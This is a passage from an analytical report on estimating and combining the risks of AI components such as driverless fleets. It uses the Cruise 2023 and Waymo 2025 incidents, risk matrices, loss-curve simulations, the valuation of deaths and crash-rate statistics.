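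| Beta factor | Yearly chance of the common cause | Expected stops a year | Chance of ten or more stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 in 9 million |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

Even a beta factor of 1% makes a mass stoppage more than 90 times as likely as independence would suggest.

Analysts can seldom estimate the beta factor from operating records in time. If it is 0.1, ten years of records would probably show about nine isolated stops and no mass stoppage, exactly like the records of a fleet with no common cause of failure. Analysts therefore have to look for what the vehicles share, such as a software version, a map, a mobile network or a team of remote agents, and ask what would happen if it failed.

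The beta factor is also a crude tool for a fleet. It suits two or three backup pumps in one room, where a single flood can plausibly disable them all. Fog in one city does not affect vehicles in another, so a fleet analyst would do better to separately estimate the chances of ten, 100 and 1,000 simultaneous stops.

Copies of a model that share a fault fail together only if they encounter the condition that triggers it at about the same time.

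### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing against a red light and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at about 18.6 miles an hour. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to find the technical cause, concluded that the car might have been unable to avoid her and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Its analysis is part of the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

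The car stopped, then moved off again with the woman underneath. Just before the impact, only her raised leg had been in view of the laser scanners that tracked objects for the collision-detection software. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact, which required the car to pull over rather than stay where it was. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map showed the lane edge incorrectly, so it drove on to find a better place to stop. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

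Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 units and reports that all of them had this fault. Cruise estimated from past driving data and simulations that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet driving 50 million miles a year would average between one such collision every two years and five a year. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles when the accident happened. The estimated rates imply a 5% to 39% chance of at least one such collision by then, so the accident fits the higher rate better, though a single event is weak evidence.

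Only one Cruise car dragged someone that night because only one encountered the trigger, a person lying in front of it. An analyst who assigned the fleet a beta factor of 1 because all 950 copies of the software were identical would have greatly overestimated the chance of many injuries at once.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and two days later Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet. A fault that had injured one person took every vehicle off the road because, once it was known, every copy of the software was suspect. If a town had relied on those cars to take patients to dialysis, it would have lost all the cars in the same week.

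Much of the later damage came through human actions. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated, found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators and city officials on 3 October. Staff played or tried to play the full video at these meetings but did not mention the dragging, and in three of them a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. The firm found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead, and blamed the suspension on the conduct of senior staff. Its finding on intent deserves less weight than its timeline, because its clients were Cruise and General Motors and it interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators.

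By January 2024 the chief executive had resigned and Cruise had dismissed nine executives, laid off 24% of its employees and cancelled its expansion, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The collision-detection software does not account for all of this. On 2 November, a week after the pause, Cruise reported that it had corrected the software, so the fault alone might have interrupted service for only a few weeks. An analyst working on the software should count the woman's additional injuries and those lost weeks. The layoffs belong in a separate scenario, with its own probability, in which managers handle an accident badly.

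### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But at about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation began to rise far above their usual volume, and some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed most of it the next day.

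In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and the rest ended when staff or others retrieved it. A summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, puts the retrievals at 63 or more. It also describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, and some of the 829 cars must have stopped more than once.

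Waymo adds that the stops had several causes, including ordinary congestion. Even if all of them had occurred at dark signals, at least three-quarters of the 7,000 crossings would have had no long stop. The harm came from hundreds of stops in the same few hours on streets that were already jammed, even though the rate per crossing might have looked tolerable.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) describes the effects of stopped Waymo cars. One delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters had to move another at a burning substation before more crews could get through. A third blocked an emergency vehicle on its way to a different fire. In seven reported incidents, cars blocked public transport, once for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold.

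The city found 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The difference of 36 does not measure the harm the cars caused. Busy staff did not record everything, which makes the figure too low, but the power cut would have led to some blockages whoever was driving, which may make it too high. SFMTA acknowledges the two effects are hard to separate. A count of human-driven cars blocking the same streets would help.

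The most useful quantity, how long each car blocked a lane, is not public. Each of the 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes by definition, for a total of at least 53 hours. This includes cars that were not obstructing anyone, and the true total could be several times larger. Waymo claims confidentiality for the detailed records, and San Francisco has asked the commission to reject such claims. The two sides also disagree on how many cars emergency crews moved. Waymo knew of two, while the city documented at least four.

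Unlike in the Cruise case, the trigger was shared, because the power cut confronted hundreds of cars with dark signals at once. They all depended on the same pool of remote agents. A single car's request for confirmation is harmless and may well prevent an accident. But Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) suggests that when requests exceed the agents' capacity, a poor system for managing them can create spiralling delays. It also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. A general principle in Williams and Yampolskiy applies here too: centralising an organisation makes it less complex but ties its parts more closely together. One pool of agents is easier to train and supervise than 800 human drivers, but one car's request can delay the answer to another's.

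Even so, the common cause did not reach the whole fleet. Republic World (2025) reported that Waymo had more than 2,500 vehicles at the time, so at most a third of them entered the affected area.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. A company director told a city hearing that cars in that region no longer need to ask about dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should shorten the queue, but it removes a human check when intersections are most confusing. It also creates a new shared input. If someone marked the wrong district, every car there would receive the same false information, so the analyst should add that event to the list of common causes.

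### What would make the harm catastrophic

Neither case was a catastrophe, but four conditions could make a similar error catastrophic: stored energy or toxic material, many identical copies, infrastructure that depends on the system, and slow recovery. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

Stored energy and toxic material limit direct harm. Williams and Yampolskiy argued in 2021 that current AI could do only as much harm as the power people put directly under its control. The stalled cars are a partial counterexample, since they delayed an ambulance without releasing any energy, but the argument is a good guide to direct harm. With its dose capped, the pump at the waterworks delivers at most 4 kilograms of chlorine an hour at normal flow. If the AI could also open a valve on a one-tonne chlorine container, a single command could release as much as the pump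 delivers in 250 hours. The analyst can establish this from pipe diagrams and valve ratings without waiting for an accident. The San Francisco cases provide no evidence about this condition, because a car moving at walking or jogging speed can injure only the few people near it.

The risk from running many identical copies is much better documented. Cruise's recall shows that every vehicle in a fleet can have the same serious fault, and the power cut shows that a shared trigger can stop many vehicles at once. Fleets are also spreading. In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2026) approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan and driverless service in more of northern and southern California. When a fleet covers a wider territory, a local power cut reaches a smaller share of it, but a faulty software update could still reach every vehicle.

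The evidence on dependent infrastructure is direct but small in scale. During the power cut, San Francisco's emergency operators received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department received 58% more over 24 hours, so the cars were blocking streets when demand for emergency services was unusually high. SFMTA reports the ambulance's delay but not what happened to the patient, so we don't know whether the delay caused injury.

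In water supply, a backup can share the fault it is meant to protect against. Suppose two neighbouring treatment works can supply each other's towns, and each has two hazardous states a year that last six hours. If these are independent, they overlap about once in 180 years. But if both works run the same chlorine model, the same 12 storms a year cause errors in both copies. If each operator independently fails to close the valve one time in six, both towns get unsafe water 12 × 1/6 × 1/6 times a year, or once in three years. These figures are invented for illustration, and a real estimate would need data on how often storms reach both rivers.

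Some of the cars were slow to recover. The city received the most incident reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call to the hotline. According to SFMTA, dispatchers had already had a similar problem during another emergency in June 2025, when they made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response.

The disruption lasted only hours because nearly all the cars could eventually drive away. Suppose a company has ten recovery crews and each needs 45 minutes per vehicle. They can clear 60 vehicles in four and a half hours, but 800 would take them 60 hours. An analyst should therefore ask what share of a fleet could restart without help if the mobile network or the remote centre failed too.

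San Francisco is concerned about an earthquake in which gas leaks could start fires while stopped vehicles block evacuation routes. The energy that causes harm would come from the fires, not the stopped vehicles. The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, along with exercises to test them. The analyst's list of scenarios therefore has to include disasters that the AI component did not cause but could make worse.

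## Combining different harms into one estimate

By this stage, the analyst has a register of harms measured in different units, such as injuries, failed deliveries and euros, with an estimated frequency for each. The seventh task is to combine these harms so that the people in charge can decide which risk to reduce first and how much to spend on it. The three main methods are a risk matrix, which sorts risks into rated boxes; an ordinal ranking, which puts harms in order without measuring them; and a simulated loss curve, which gives the probability of each size of total loss.

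| Method | What the analyst supplies | What it produces | Can it add risks together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk matrix | A frequency band and a severity band for each risk | A rating, such as low, medium or high | No |
| Ordinal ranking | An order of severity and records of past incidents | An order of priority | No |
| Simulated loss curve | Probability distributions for events and losses | The probability of each total loss | Yes |

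### Risk matrices

A risk matrix, such as Khlaaf's 20-cell index, assigns a rating to each combination of frequency band and severity band. Camacho and colleagues observe that most current approaches to AI risk are qualitative and often use nothing beyond a matrix, despite its well-known shortcomings.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox described these shortcomings in a 2008 paper, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* One is that a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating, which the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains with Cox's proof. In a constructed example, the company with 40 delivery robots calls an event "occasional" if it happens one to ten times a year. It calls a loss "serious" if it is between €1,000 and €10,000, and "severe" if it is larger.

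| Risk | Frequency | Loss each time | Rating | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot damages a parked car | 8 a year (occasional) | €9,000 (serious) | Medium | €72,000 |
| A van crushes a robot | 2 a year (occasional) | €12,000 (severe) | High | €24,000 |

The matrix ranks the crushed robots first, although the damaged cars cost three times as much. Two events and eight fall in the same frequency band, while a small difference in severity happens to cross a boundary. Narrower bands would make such errors smaller, but two similar risks can always fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

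The errors are worse when frequent events tend to be less severe than rare ones. Suppose another matrix divides yearly probability into two bands at 0.5 and loss into two bands at €50,000. It rates a risk "medium" if either value is in the upper band and "low" otherwise.

| Yearly probability | Loss | Rating | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | €65,000 | Medium | €6,500 |
| 0.30 | €45,000 | Low | €13,500 |
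| 0.40 | €35,000 | Low | €14,000 |
| 0.65 | €10,000 | Medium | €6,500 |

Both "low" risks are more than twice as large as both "medium" ones. The matrix therefore never puts the larger risk first, which a coin toss would do half the time. In a passage quoted by Wolters Kluwer, Cox accepted that matrices can be very useful when probability and severity rise together, but warned that in practice it may be common for more likely harms to be less severe. This is plausible for many AI components. A vision model, for example, may make harmless mistakes every day and a fatal one once in many years.

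A matrix also gives no rule for adding risks, so nobody can tell how many low risks equal a medium one. An analyst could exploit this by splitting one risk into several. If the robot company recorded damage to parked cars separately for each of ten districts, each entry would have a frequency of about 0.8 a year and fall into the "rare" band. One medium risk could then become ten low ones, even though the number of damaged cars stayed the same. A matrix is still a quick way to sort a long list of risks when the analyst has no numbers, but it can't show whether a €50,000 braking system is worth buying.

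### AI Harmonics and ordinal ranking

An ordinal ranking requires people to agree only on which harm is worse, not how much worse. *AI Harmonics* applies such a ranking to incidents from AIAAC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. Experts had recorded who was harmed in each incident and what kind of harm they suffered, producing 816 annotations.

The researchers then ranked nine groups of victims from least to most severe: artists and content creators, subjects, businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government, and the general public. They chose this order for illustration, and anyone who uses the method can substitute another. For each category of harm, the method calculates what share of the annotations concerns each group, plots the cumulative share against the group's rank, and takes the area under the curve. This area simplifies to

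score = (average rank − 0.5) / number of groups

A category therefore gets a high score if its victims mostly belong to highly ranked groups. The researchers also calculated the lowest and highest scores each category could get if the groups were ranked in any other order.

| Category of harm | Score | Range under other orders |
|---|---|---|
| Political and economic | 0.85 | 0.13–0.86 |
| Physical | 0.73 | 0.13–0.86 |
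| Psychological | 0.73 | 0.19–0.80 |
| Emotional and psychological | 0.70 | 0.18–0.81 |
| Societal and cultural | 0.70 | 0.24–0.76 |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 0.67 | 0.21–0.78 |
| Reputational | 0.67 | 0.23–0.76 |
| Autonomy | 0.53 | 0.19–0.80 |
| Financial and business | 0.51 | 0.35–0.67 |

*AI Harmonics* concludes that political and physical harms need the most urgent attention. But political harm comes first largely because it tends to affect government and the general public, the two groups the researchers ranked highest. Reversing that ranking would change each score to one minus its original value and put financial harm first.

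The researchers tested how stable the results were by randomly swapping neighbouring groups up to five times. The order of the categories hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. The highest and lowest categories stayed the same even after the researchers removed 80% of the annotations. The results therefore hold up under small disagreements and missing data, but people may disagree about much more than neighbouring ranks. For example, many would put vulnerable groups above government.

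The ranking describes who the victim is and not how badly they are hurt, which is a greater problem for a physical system. In a hypothetical example, the robot company ranks its own staff 1, adult pedestrians 2, and children and disabled people 3. Ten injuries affect five staff, three adults and two children, for an average rank of 1.7 and a score of 0.40. Ten blocked pavements affect one member of staff, two adults and seven disabled people, for an average rank of 2.6 and a score of 0.70. The method would put the blocked pavements ahead of the injuries, even if the injuries were broken bones. The company could avoid this by ranking incidents by severity, from a bruise to a death, which the framework allows when a data set doesn't identify the victims.

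The score also leaves out how often a harm occurs, because it uses only shares within each category. Ten incidents get the same score as 1,000 with the same mix of victims. Human rights had the highest counts in the data, including 40 annotations for vulnerable groups and 39 for users, but it ranks in the lower half.

The method also doesn't fully avoid numerical assumptions. *AI Harmonics* presents the score as independent of the distances between ranks, but an average of ranks treats every step as equal. Moving a victim from rank 1 to rank 2 raises the score as much as moving one from rank 8 to rank 9. The paper also validates the score against an older measure, the Criticality Index, but their agreement is weak evidence because the paper proves that each measure is a linear function of the other. The method can help a regulator decide which incidents to investigate first, but an engineer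 comparing the cost of a safeguard with the harm it prevents needs to quantify both.

### Loss curves, value at risk and conditional value at risk

An analyst can produce a loss curve with a Monte Carlo simulation, which models the period, usually a year, thousands of times. Each run randomly draws the number of events and the damage each one does, then adds up the losses.

Two figures commonly summarise the high-loss end of the curve. The 95% value at risk (VaR) is the total annual loss exceeded in only 5% of years. The 95% conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average total loss in those years.

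Suppose the robot company simulates 100 years and sorts them by loss. The 95th lowest loss is €60,000, and the five years above it cost €70,000, €80,000, €100,000, €150,000 and €600,000. The VaR is €60,000, and the CVaR is the average of the last five, €200,000. If the worst year had cost €1.6 million, the VaR would be the same but the CVaR would double to €400,000. CVaR therefore reflects how bad the worst years are, which VaR does not, but it depends on a few extreme results and so needs many more simulated years for a stable estimate.

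### The rental fleet

In a preprint released in January 2024, Camacho and colleagues calculate a loss curve for the owner of a fleet of automated rental vehicles who wants to improve its cybersecurity. They describe the case as a simplified version of a real one.

The model divides the vehicle into three blocks. The perception block contains sensors such as radar and laser scanners and identifies nearby objects. The location block estimates the vehicle's position, for example by GPS. The decision and control block uses their information to choose speed and direction. Attackers can enter through the perception block or the location block, but can reach the decision and control block only through one of those two.

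The simulation of one year works as follows.

1. It draws the number of attacks. On average, there are 32 denial-of-service attacks, which may lock customers out of a vehicle until someone pays a ransom, and 2.75 supply-chain attacks, such as a malicious software update. A cyberterrorist group attempts four attacks and a criminal gang three.
2. For each attack by these two groups, it decides whether the attacker chooses this company or one of two competitors. The model assumes that attackers pick the target with the greatest expected benefit, and draws their preferences at random because the owner doesn't know them.
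3. It draws the point of entry. On average, eight in 13 denial-of-service attacks enter through the location block, four through perception and one through both.
4. It draws whether the attack succeeds and whether it spreads. Without new defences, a denial-of-service attack on the perception block succeeds 90% of the time, and then has an 89% chance of spreading to the decision block.
5. It draws the losses from the attack and combines them.
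6. It adds the losses from all the year's attacks.

The researchers repeated this 10,000 times for the vehicle in its initial state, with basic insurance and no new defences.

The rule for combining losses depends on the type of impact. Financial loss, such as the cost of stolen data, is counted once per attack. Equipment damage is added up across the affected blocks, because the owner has to repair each one. The cost of downtime is the longest downtime of any block multiplied by €100 an hour, because the vehicle can't be rented until the last block works again.

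For example, take a supply-chain attack that enters through perception and spreads to the decision block, with every loss at its average. The financial loss is €20,000. Equipment damage is €18,000 in one block and €20,000 in the other, or €38,000 in total. The blocks are out of action for 34 and 32 hours, but these hours overlap, so only the longer downtime counts, and it costs 34 × €100, or €3,400. The total loss is €61,400, or €36,700 after the basic insurance pays 65% of the equipment damage.

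A final rule multiplies each type of loss by a weight and adds the results. If all the losses are in euros and matter equally, each weight is 1 and the result is an ordinary total. An owner who considers a euro lost to downtime twice as harmful as a euro of other losses, perhaps because customers leave, could give downtime a weight of 2.

### Choosing the defences

The owner can buy any of three defences: a firewall and internet gateway for €1,250, a module that makes the machine-learning models harder to fool for €300, and a package of patch management, intrusion detection and vulnerability scanning for €1,750. The law in the example requires at least basic insurance, but the owner can choose a more expensive policy that also covers downtime. The owner can afford 12 of the 16 possible combinations on a budget of €3,400.

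| Combination | Cost | Expected loss | Cost plus expected loss | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic insurance, robust models, patching package | €2,300 | €22,835 | €25,135 | −0.0025 |
| Broader insurance, firewall, robust models | €2,950 | €43,919 | €46,869 | −0.0047 |
| Basic insurance, firewall, robust models | €1,800 | €48,186 | €49,986 | −0.0050 |

The first combination is best, and it moves the whole loss curve down.

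| Measure | Before new defences | With the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| 95% VaR | €1.32 million | €59,520 |
| 95% CVaR | €1.498 million | €72,756 |
| Probability of a year without loss | 0 | 17.4% |

Camacho and colleagues rank the combinations by expected utility, a score that can give large losses extra weight. Their formula is

utility = 1 − exp(ρ × (loss + cost))

where ρ measures the owner's aversion to risk. They set ρ at 10⁻⁷, which is so low that it hardly matters. For losses of this size, the formula gives almost exactly −ρ times the loss plus the cost. The first row of the table shows this, since −10⁻⁷ × 25,135 is −0.0025. The ranking therefore nearly follows expected cost, and the VaR and CVaR play no part in the choice.

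This is little risk aversion. An owner facing a 1% chance of losing €1 million, an expected loss of €10,000, would pay at most about €10,500 to avoid the gamble with ρ at 10⁻⁷, compared with about €540,000 with ρ at 10⁻⁵. Camacho and colleagues tried values up to 10⁻³ and found that the best combination stayed first, while the second and third changed places. The choice is robust to ρ mainly because the best combination's expected loss is about half that of the next best.

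The budget has a larger effect. Basic insurance with all three defences would cost €3,450, only €50 over the limit, because insurance becomes cheaper as defences improve. A rough calculation from the published inputs suggests that adding the firewall to the best combination would cost an extra €1,150 and reduce the expected financial loss to denial-of-service attacks from about €18,000 to €10,000 a year. An owner who saw this would probably raise the budget. The analyst should therefore report the best option and any that narrowly missed a constraint.

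### How far to trust the figures

More runs make the simulation more precise, but its accuracy depends on the inputs. Camacho and colleagues took these from public sources and from two experts on their own team, one in cybersecurity and one in financial planning. They based the average of 32 denial-of-service attacks a year on the number of US transport organisations that reported such attacks in 2022, but a count of victims across an industry does not give the number of attacks on one company. The initial result depends largely on this input. With 32 attacks a year, a 90% success rate and an average financial loss of €21,000, denial-of-service attacks cost about €600,000 a year, excluding downtime. With three attacks a year, they would cost less than €60,000.

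The large improvement also follows mostly from an assumption. The experts assumed that buying the patching package would cut the success rate of denial-of-service attacks on the perception block from 90% to 5%. The simulation shows what such an effective defence would be worth, but it isn't evidence that the package is that effective. For defences inside the AI component, the paper suggests getting better figures from experiments that measure a model's accuracy as attacks become stronger. In its example, a moderate attack reduces an undefended image classifier's accuracy to about 87%, while three defended versions stay at about 93%.

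The insurance prices are another sign that the inputs are illustrative. Without new defences, the basic policy costs €600 a year, but by the model's own averages the insurer would have to pay over €26,000 for supply-chain attacks alone.

It is also unclear how the result applies to a fleet, because the insurance prices and the hourly cost of downtime are for a single vehicle. For a fleet of 50, the simulation would need to draw the number of vehicles that each attack affects. Multiplying the curve by 50 would assume that every attack hits all of them, and simulating 50 independent vehicles would ignore common-cause failures, such as a malicious update that could reach the whole fleet.

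The case covers only attacks and leaves out ordinary errors by the AI components. The same method could include these errors as another type of event, with their frequency estimated from testing. Suppose a vehicle's perception block makes a dangerous error once a month, and one error in 100 leads to a crash that costs €15,000. This adds 12 × 0.01 × €15,000, or €1,800 a year, to the expected loss. That is small compared with the €22,835 from attacks, but a firewall would not reduce it. Better training data might, and an estimate that covers only attacks would leave out that benefit.

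Another quantitative study, *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attack*, emphasises rare but very expensive outcomes. It covers evasion attacks (which fool a finished model), poisoning attacks (which corrupt its training data), and attacks on privacy. Security managers can use it to compare defences in financial terms, but it too excludes ordinary model errors.

Camacho and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is technical and requires intensive modelling, but argue that the values at stake justify the effort. They also expect analysts to reuse many distributions for similar components. The argument is convincing for expensive decisions. Analysts can at least inspect and correct each input, while a "high" rating in a matrix offers no comparable way to check the reasoning. If someone doubts the figure of 32 attacks, the analyst can change it and rerun the simulation,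 which took about ten minutes on a laptop for all 12 combinations.

### Adding deaths and injuries

The rental company's three impacts leave out deaths and injuries. The model puts a monetary value on deaths only in the attackers' calculations. It represents the cyberterrorists' desire for notoriety partly by the number of people they expect to kill, at €6 million per death. Before new defences, they expect 25 deaths from an attack that fools the vehicle's machine-learning models. That is the attackers' expectation rather than a forecast, but the company's loss from the same attack includes no deaths. A single death valued at €6 million would be four times the initial CVaR.

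The €6 million is a value of statistical life, which puts a monetary value on small changes in the risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay €60 to reduce their risk of dying by one in 100,000, they would together pay €6 million to prevent one expected death. Camacho and colleagues took the figure from an estimate for Spain and note that people easily mistake the term for the price of a particular person's life.

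An analyst can use such a value to add deaths to the other losses, or can keep deaths separate and set a limit on them. In the constructed example below, a company chooses among three speed limits for its vehicles. The money column includes lost business, repairs and operating costs.

| Speed limit | Money lost a year | Expected deaths a year | Total with deaths at €6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | €200,000 | 0.020 | €320,000 |
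| Medium | €260,000 | 0.008 | €308,000 |
| Low | €330,000 | 0.002 | €342,000 |

The company chooses the high speed limit if it ignores deaths and the medium one if it prices each death at €6 million. It has to choose the low one if it allows at most 0.005 expected deaths a year.

The main argument for putting a price on deaths is that it makes the trade-off explicit. Leaving deaths out of the total gives them a value of zero, which hardly anyone would defend. A price also helps a company or regulator treat projects consistently, rather than spending €50 million to prevent a death in one place while refusing to spend €1 million in another. It rewards every reduction in risk, however small.

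One objection is that a price lets savings for the company compensate for danger to other people. The owner earns more from faster vehicles, but a pedestrian who bears the risk may get nothing. The objectives tree also lists deaths and injuries among losses that money does not measure directly, so pricing them requires a further judgement. A price also hides uncertainty about the number of deaths. If the medium speed limit could cause anywhere from 0.002 to 0.03 expected deaths a year, its total would range from €272,000 to €440,000, and that limit might no longer be the best choice.

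A separate limit on expected deaths keeps that estimate visible and prevents higher revenue from offsetting it. It also fits engineering practice, where safety targets already limit the frequency of dangerous failures. But someone has to justify the limit, which again raises the question of how much to spend to prevent a death. Moving from the medium to the low speed limit costs €70,000 and prevents 0.006 expected deaths, or about €11.7 million per death prevented. A company that insists on the low speed limit is therefore willing to spend at least that much. A limit on expected deaths also gives a company no reason to improve once it has met the limit, and it may rule out every available option.

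If the company does add priced deaths to its loss curve, it should not rely on the 95% VaR. With 0.008 expected deaths a year, a death occurs in fewer than one year in 100, so the VaR hardly changes. The CVaR would rise by nearly €1 million, because all the years with a death are among the worst 5%. Injuries need separate treatment too, since a limit on deaths alone would not limit injuries. The analyst could price each grade of injury or set a limit for each.

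The two methods work better together. The company could first reject every option above 0.01 expected deaths a year, which removes the high speed limit however much it earns. It could then compare the other two at €6 million per death and choose the medium speed limit. The report to its directors should show the 0.008 expected deaths beside the €308,000, because a different price per death or a stricter risk limit could change the decision.

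## Checking the estimate and deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The analyst's last task is to compare the estimate with operating data and with the acceptance criteria. Analysts can use operating data to measure the rate of common events, such as minor crashes, within months. Deaths are so rare that collecting enough evidence takes years even with a large fleet, and a small fleet may never provide enough.

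### What a record without accidents proves

If events occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in n units of use is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn reaches about 3. So after n units without an event, the analyst can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. The formula Patel and Jung use for perception tests gives nearly the same result when the rate is low.

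The operator of a driverless fleet needs 300 million miles without a death to show that the fleet causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, and more miles if any deaths occur. The target is realistic, since US drivers have had between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026).

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below one per 100 million |
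|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 474 million |
| 2 | 630 million |
| 3 | 775 million |

A fleet that only just met the target would have a 5% chance of driving 300 million miles without a death. Even a fleet ten times safer would have a 26% chance of at least one death over the same distance. Failing this test is therefore weak evidence that a fleet is dangerous.

The time needed depends on the size of the fleet. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), and Waymo reports 271.3 million by June 2026. At that pace, 300 million miles would take about 18 months. The company with 40 delivery robots, each covering 20 miles a day, would need about 1,000 years. It can check only the more frequent events in its scenarios, such as emergency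 stops, and has to calculate the death rate from those.

The analyst also has to choose the right unit of use. Suppose the waterworks retrains its chlorine model and then has three years without unsafe water. With years as the unit, the 3/n bound is one hazardous state a year. But if those years were dry and had only six storms in total, the analyst can conclude only that the model fails in fewer than 39% of storms (by the exact formula, because 3/n is too rough for six trials). At that rate, an ordinary year with 12 storms could have almost five hazardous states.

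### Software updates and new cities

The bound assumes that the rate stays constant, and a software update can change it. In a hypothetical example, a fleet has driven 240 million miles without a death, 200 million with the old software and 40 million with a new release. If the old miles count in full, the upper bound is 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. If they count for half, it is 2.1, and if they don't count at all, it is 7.5. Statistics can't determine how much the old miles should count, so engineers have to justify the weight by showing what the update changed.

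Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. It argues that dividing them would leave too little data for each release, and that recent releases account for most of the miles because the fleet has grown. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the service's overall effect so far, but it could hide a recent release that is worse than its predecessors. Herd and colleagues describe shadow mode, in which new software runs alongside the old and its outputs have no effect, so developers can gather evidence about a release before it controls a vehicle.

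Expanding to a new city changes the driving conditions rather than the software. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco. None of its current cities has much snow, so its 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in snow.

### What the crash statistics show about injuries

Waymo publishes the largest comparison of driverless cars with human drivers. It covers ordinary streets in five areas and counts every crash in which a Waymo car made contact, whoever was at fault. The human figures come from police reports in the same counties, with more weight on the districts where Waymo drives most. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published differences. The intervals are rough and treat the human rate as exact.

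| Outcome, to June 2026 | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |

Waymo's staff wrote the peer-reviewed papers behind the method, so an independent check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, published one in July 2026 as a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used the crashes that operators had reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were scrapes that a human driver would never report, so the researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police.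 They kept the doubtful cases, which biases the result against Waymo.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same four urban areas had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles. Both figures exclude freeways.

| Highest severity in the crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
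| All crashes | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Unknown | 7 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.72 (0.34–1.50) |
| Death | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | Not calculated |

Even if all seven crashes of unknown severity had injured somebody, Waymo's injury rate would still be 72% below the human rate. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo also had 92% fewer insurance claims for bodily injury than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars, according to a study summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. Waymo worked on that study with the insurer Swiss Re, so it is not fully independent.

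The estimates for smaller groups in the IIHS data are much less certain. Waymo's rate in Austin was 3% above the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles (mileage from Collision Repair Mag). The ratio for crashes with cyclists was 1.19, with a wide interval of 0.38 to 3.69 because there were only three such crashes. Waymo's larger data set shows 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists.

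Some of the difference may also come from the roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or lower, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues could not correct for this because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit. They also limit their conclusions to Waymo, the only operator that publishes enough mileage for a comparison.

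### Empty cars and human benchmarks

A driverless car often travels with nobody inside, so fewer people can be hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 28% of driverless vehicle crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of crashes with human drivers. For driverless vehicles carrying passengers, the share was 44%. The absence of occupants therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap between driverless vehicles and human drivers.

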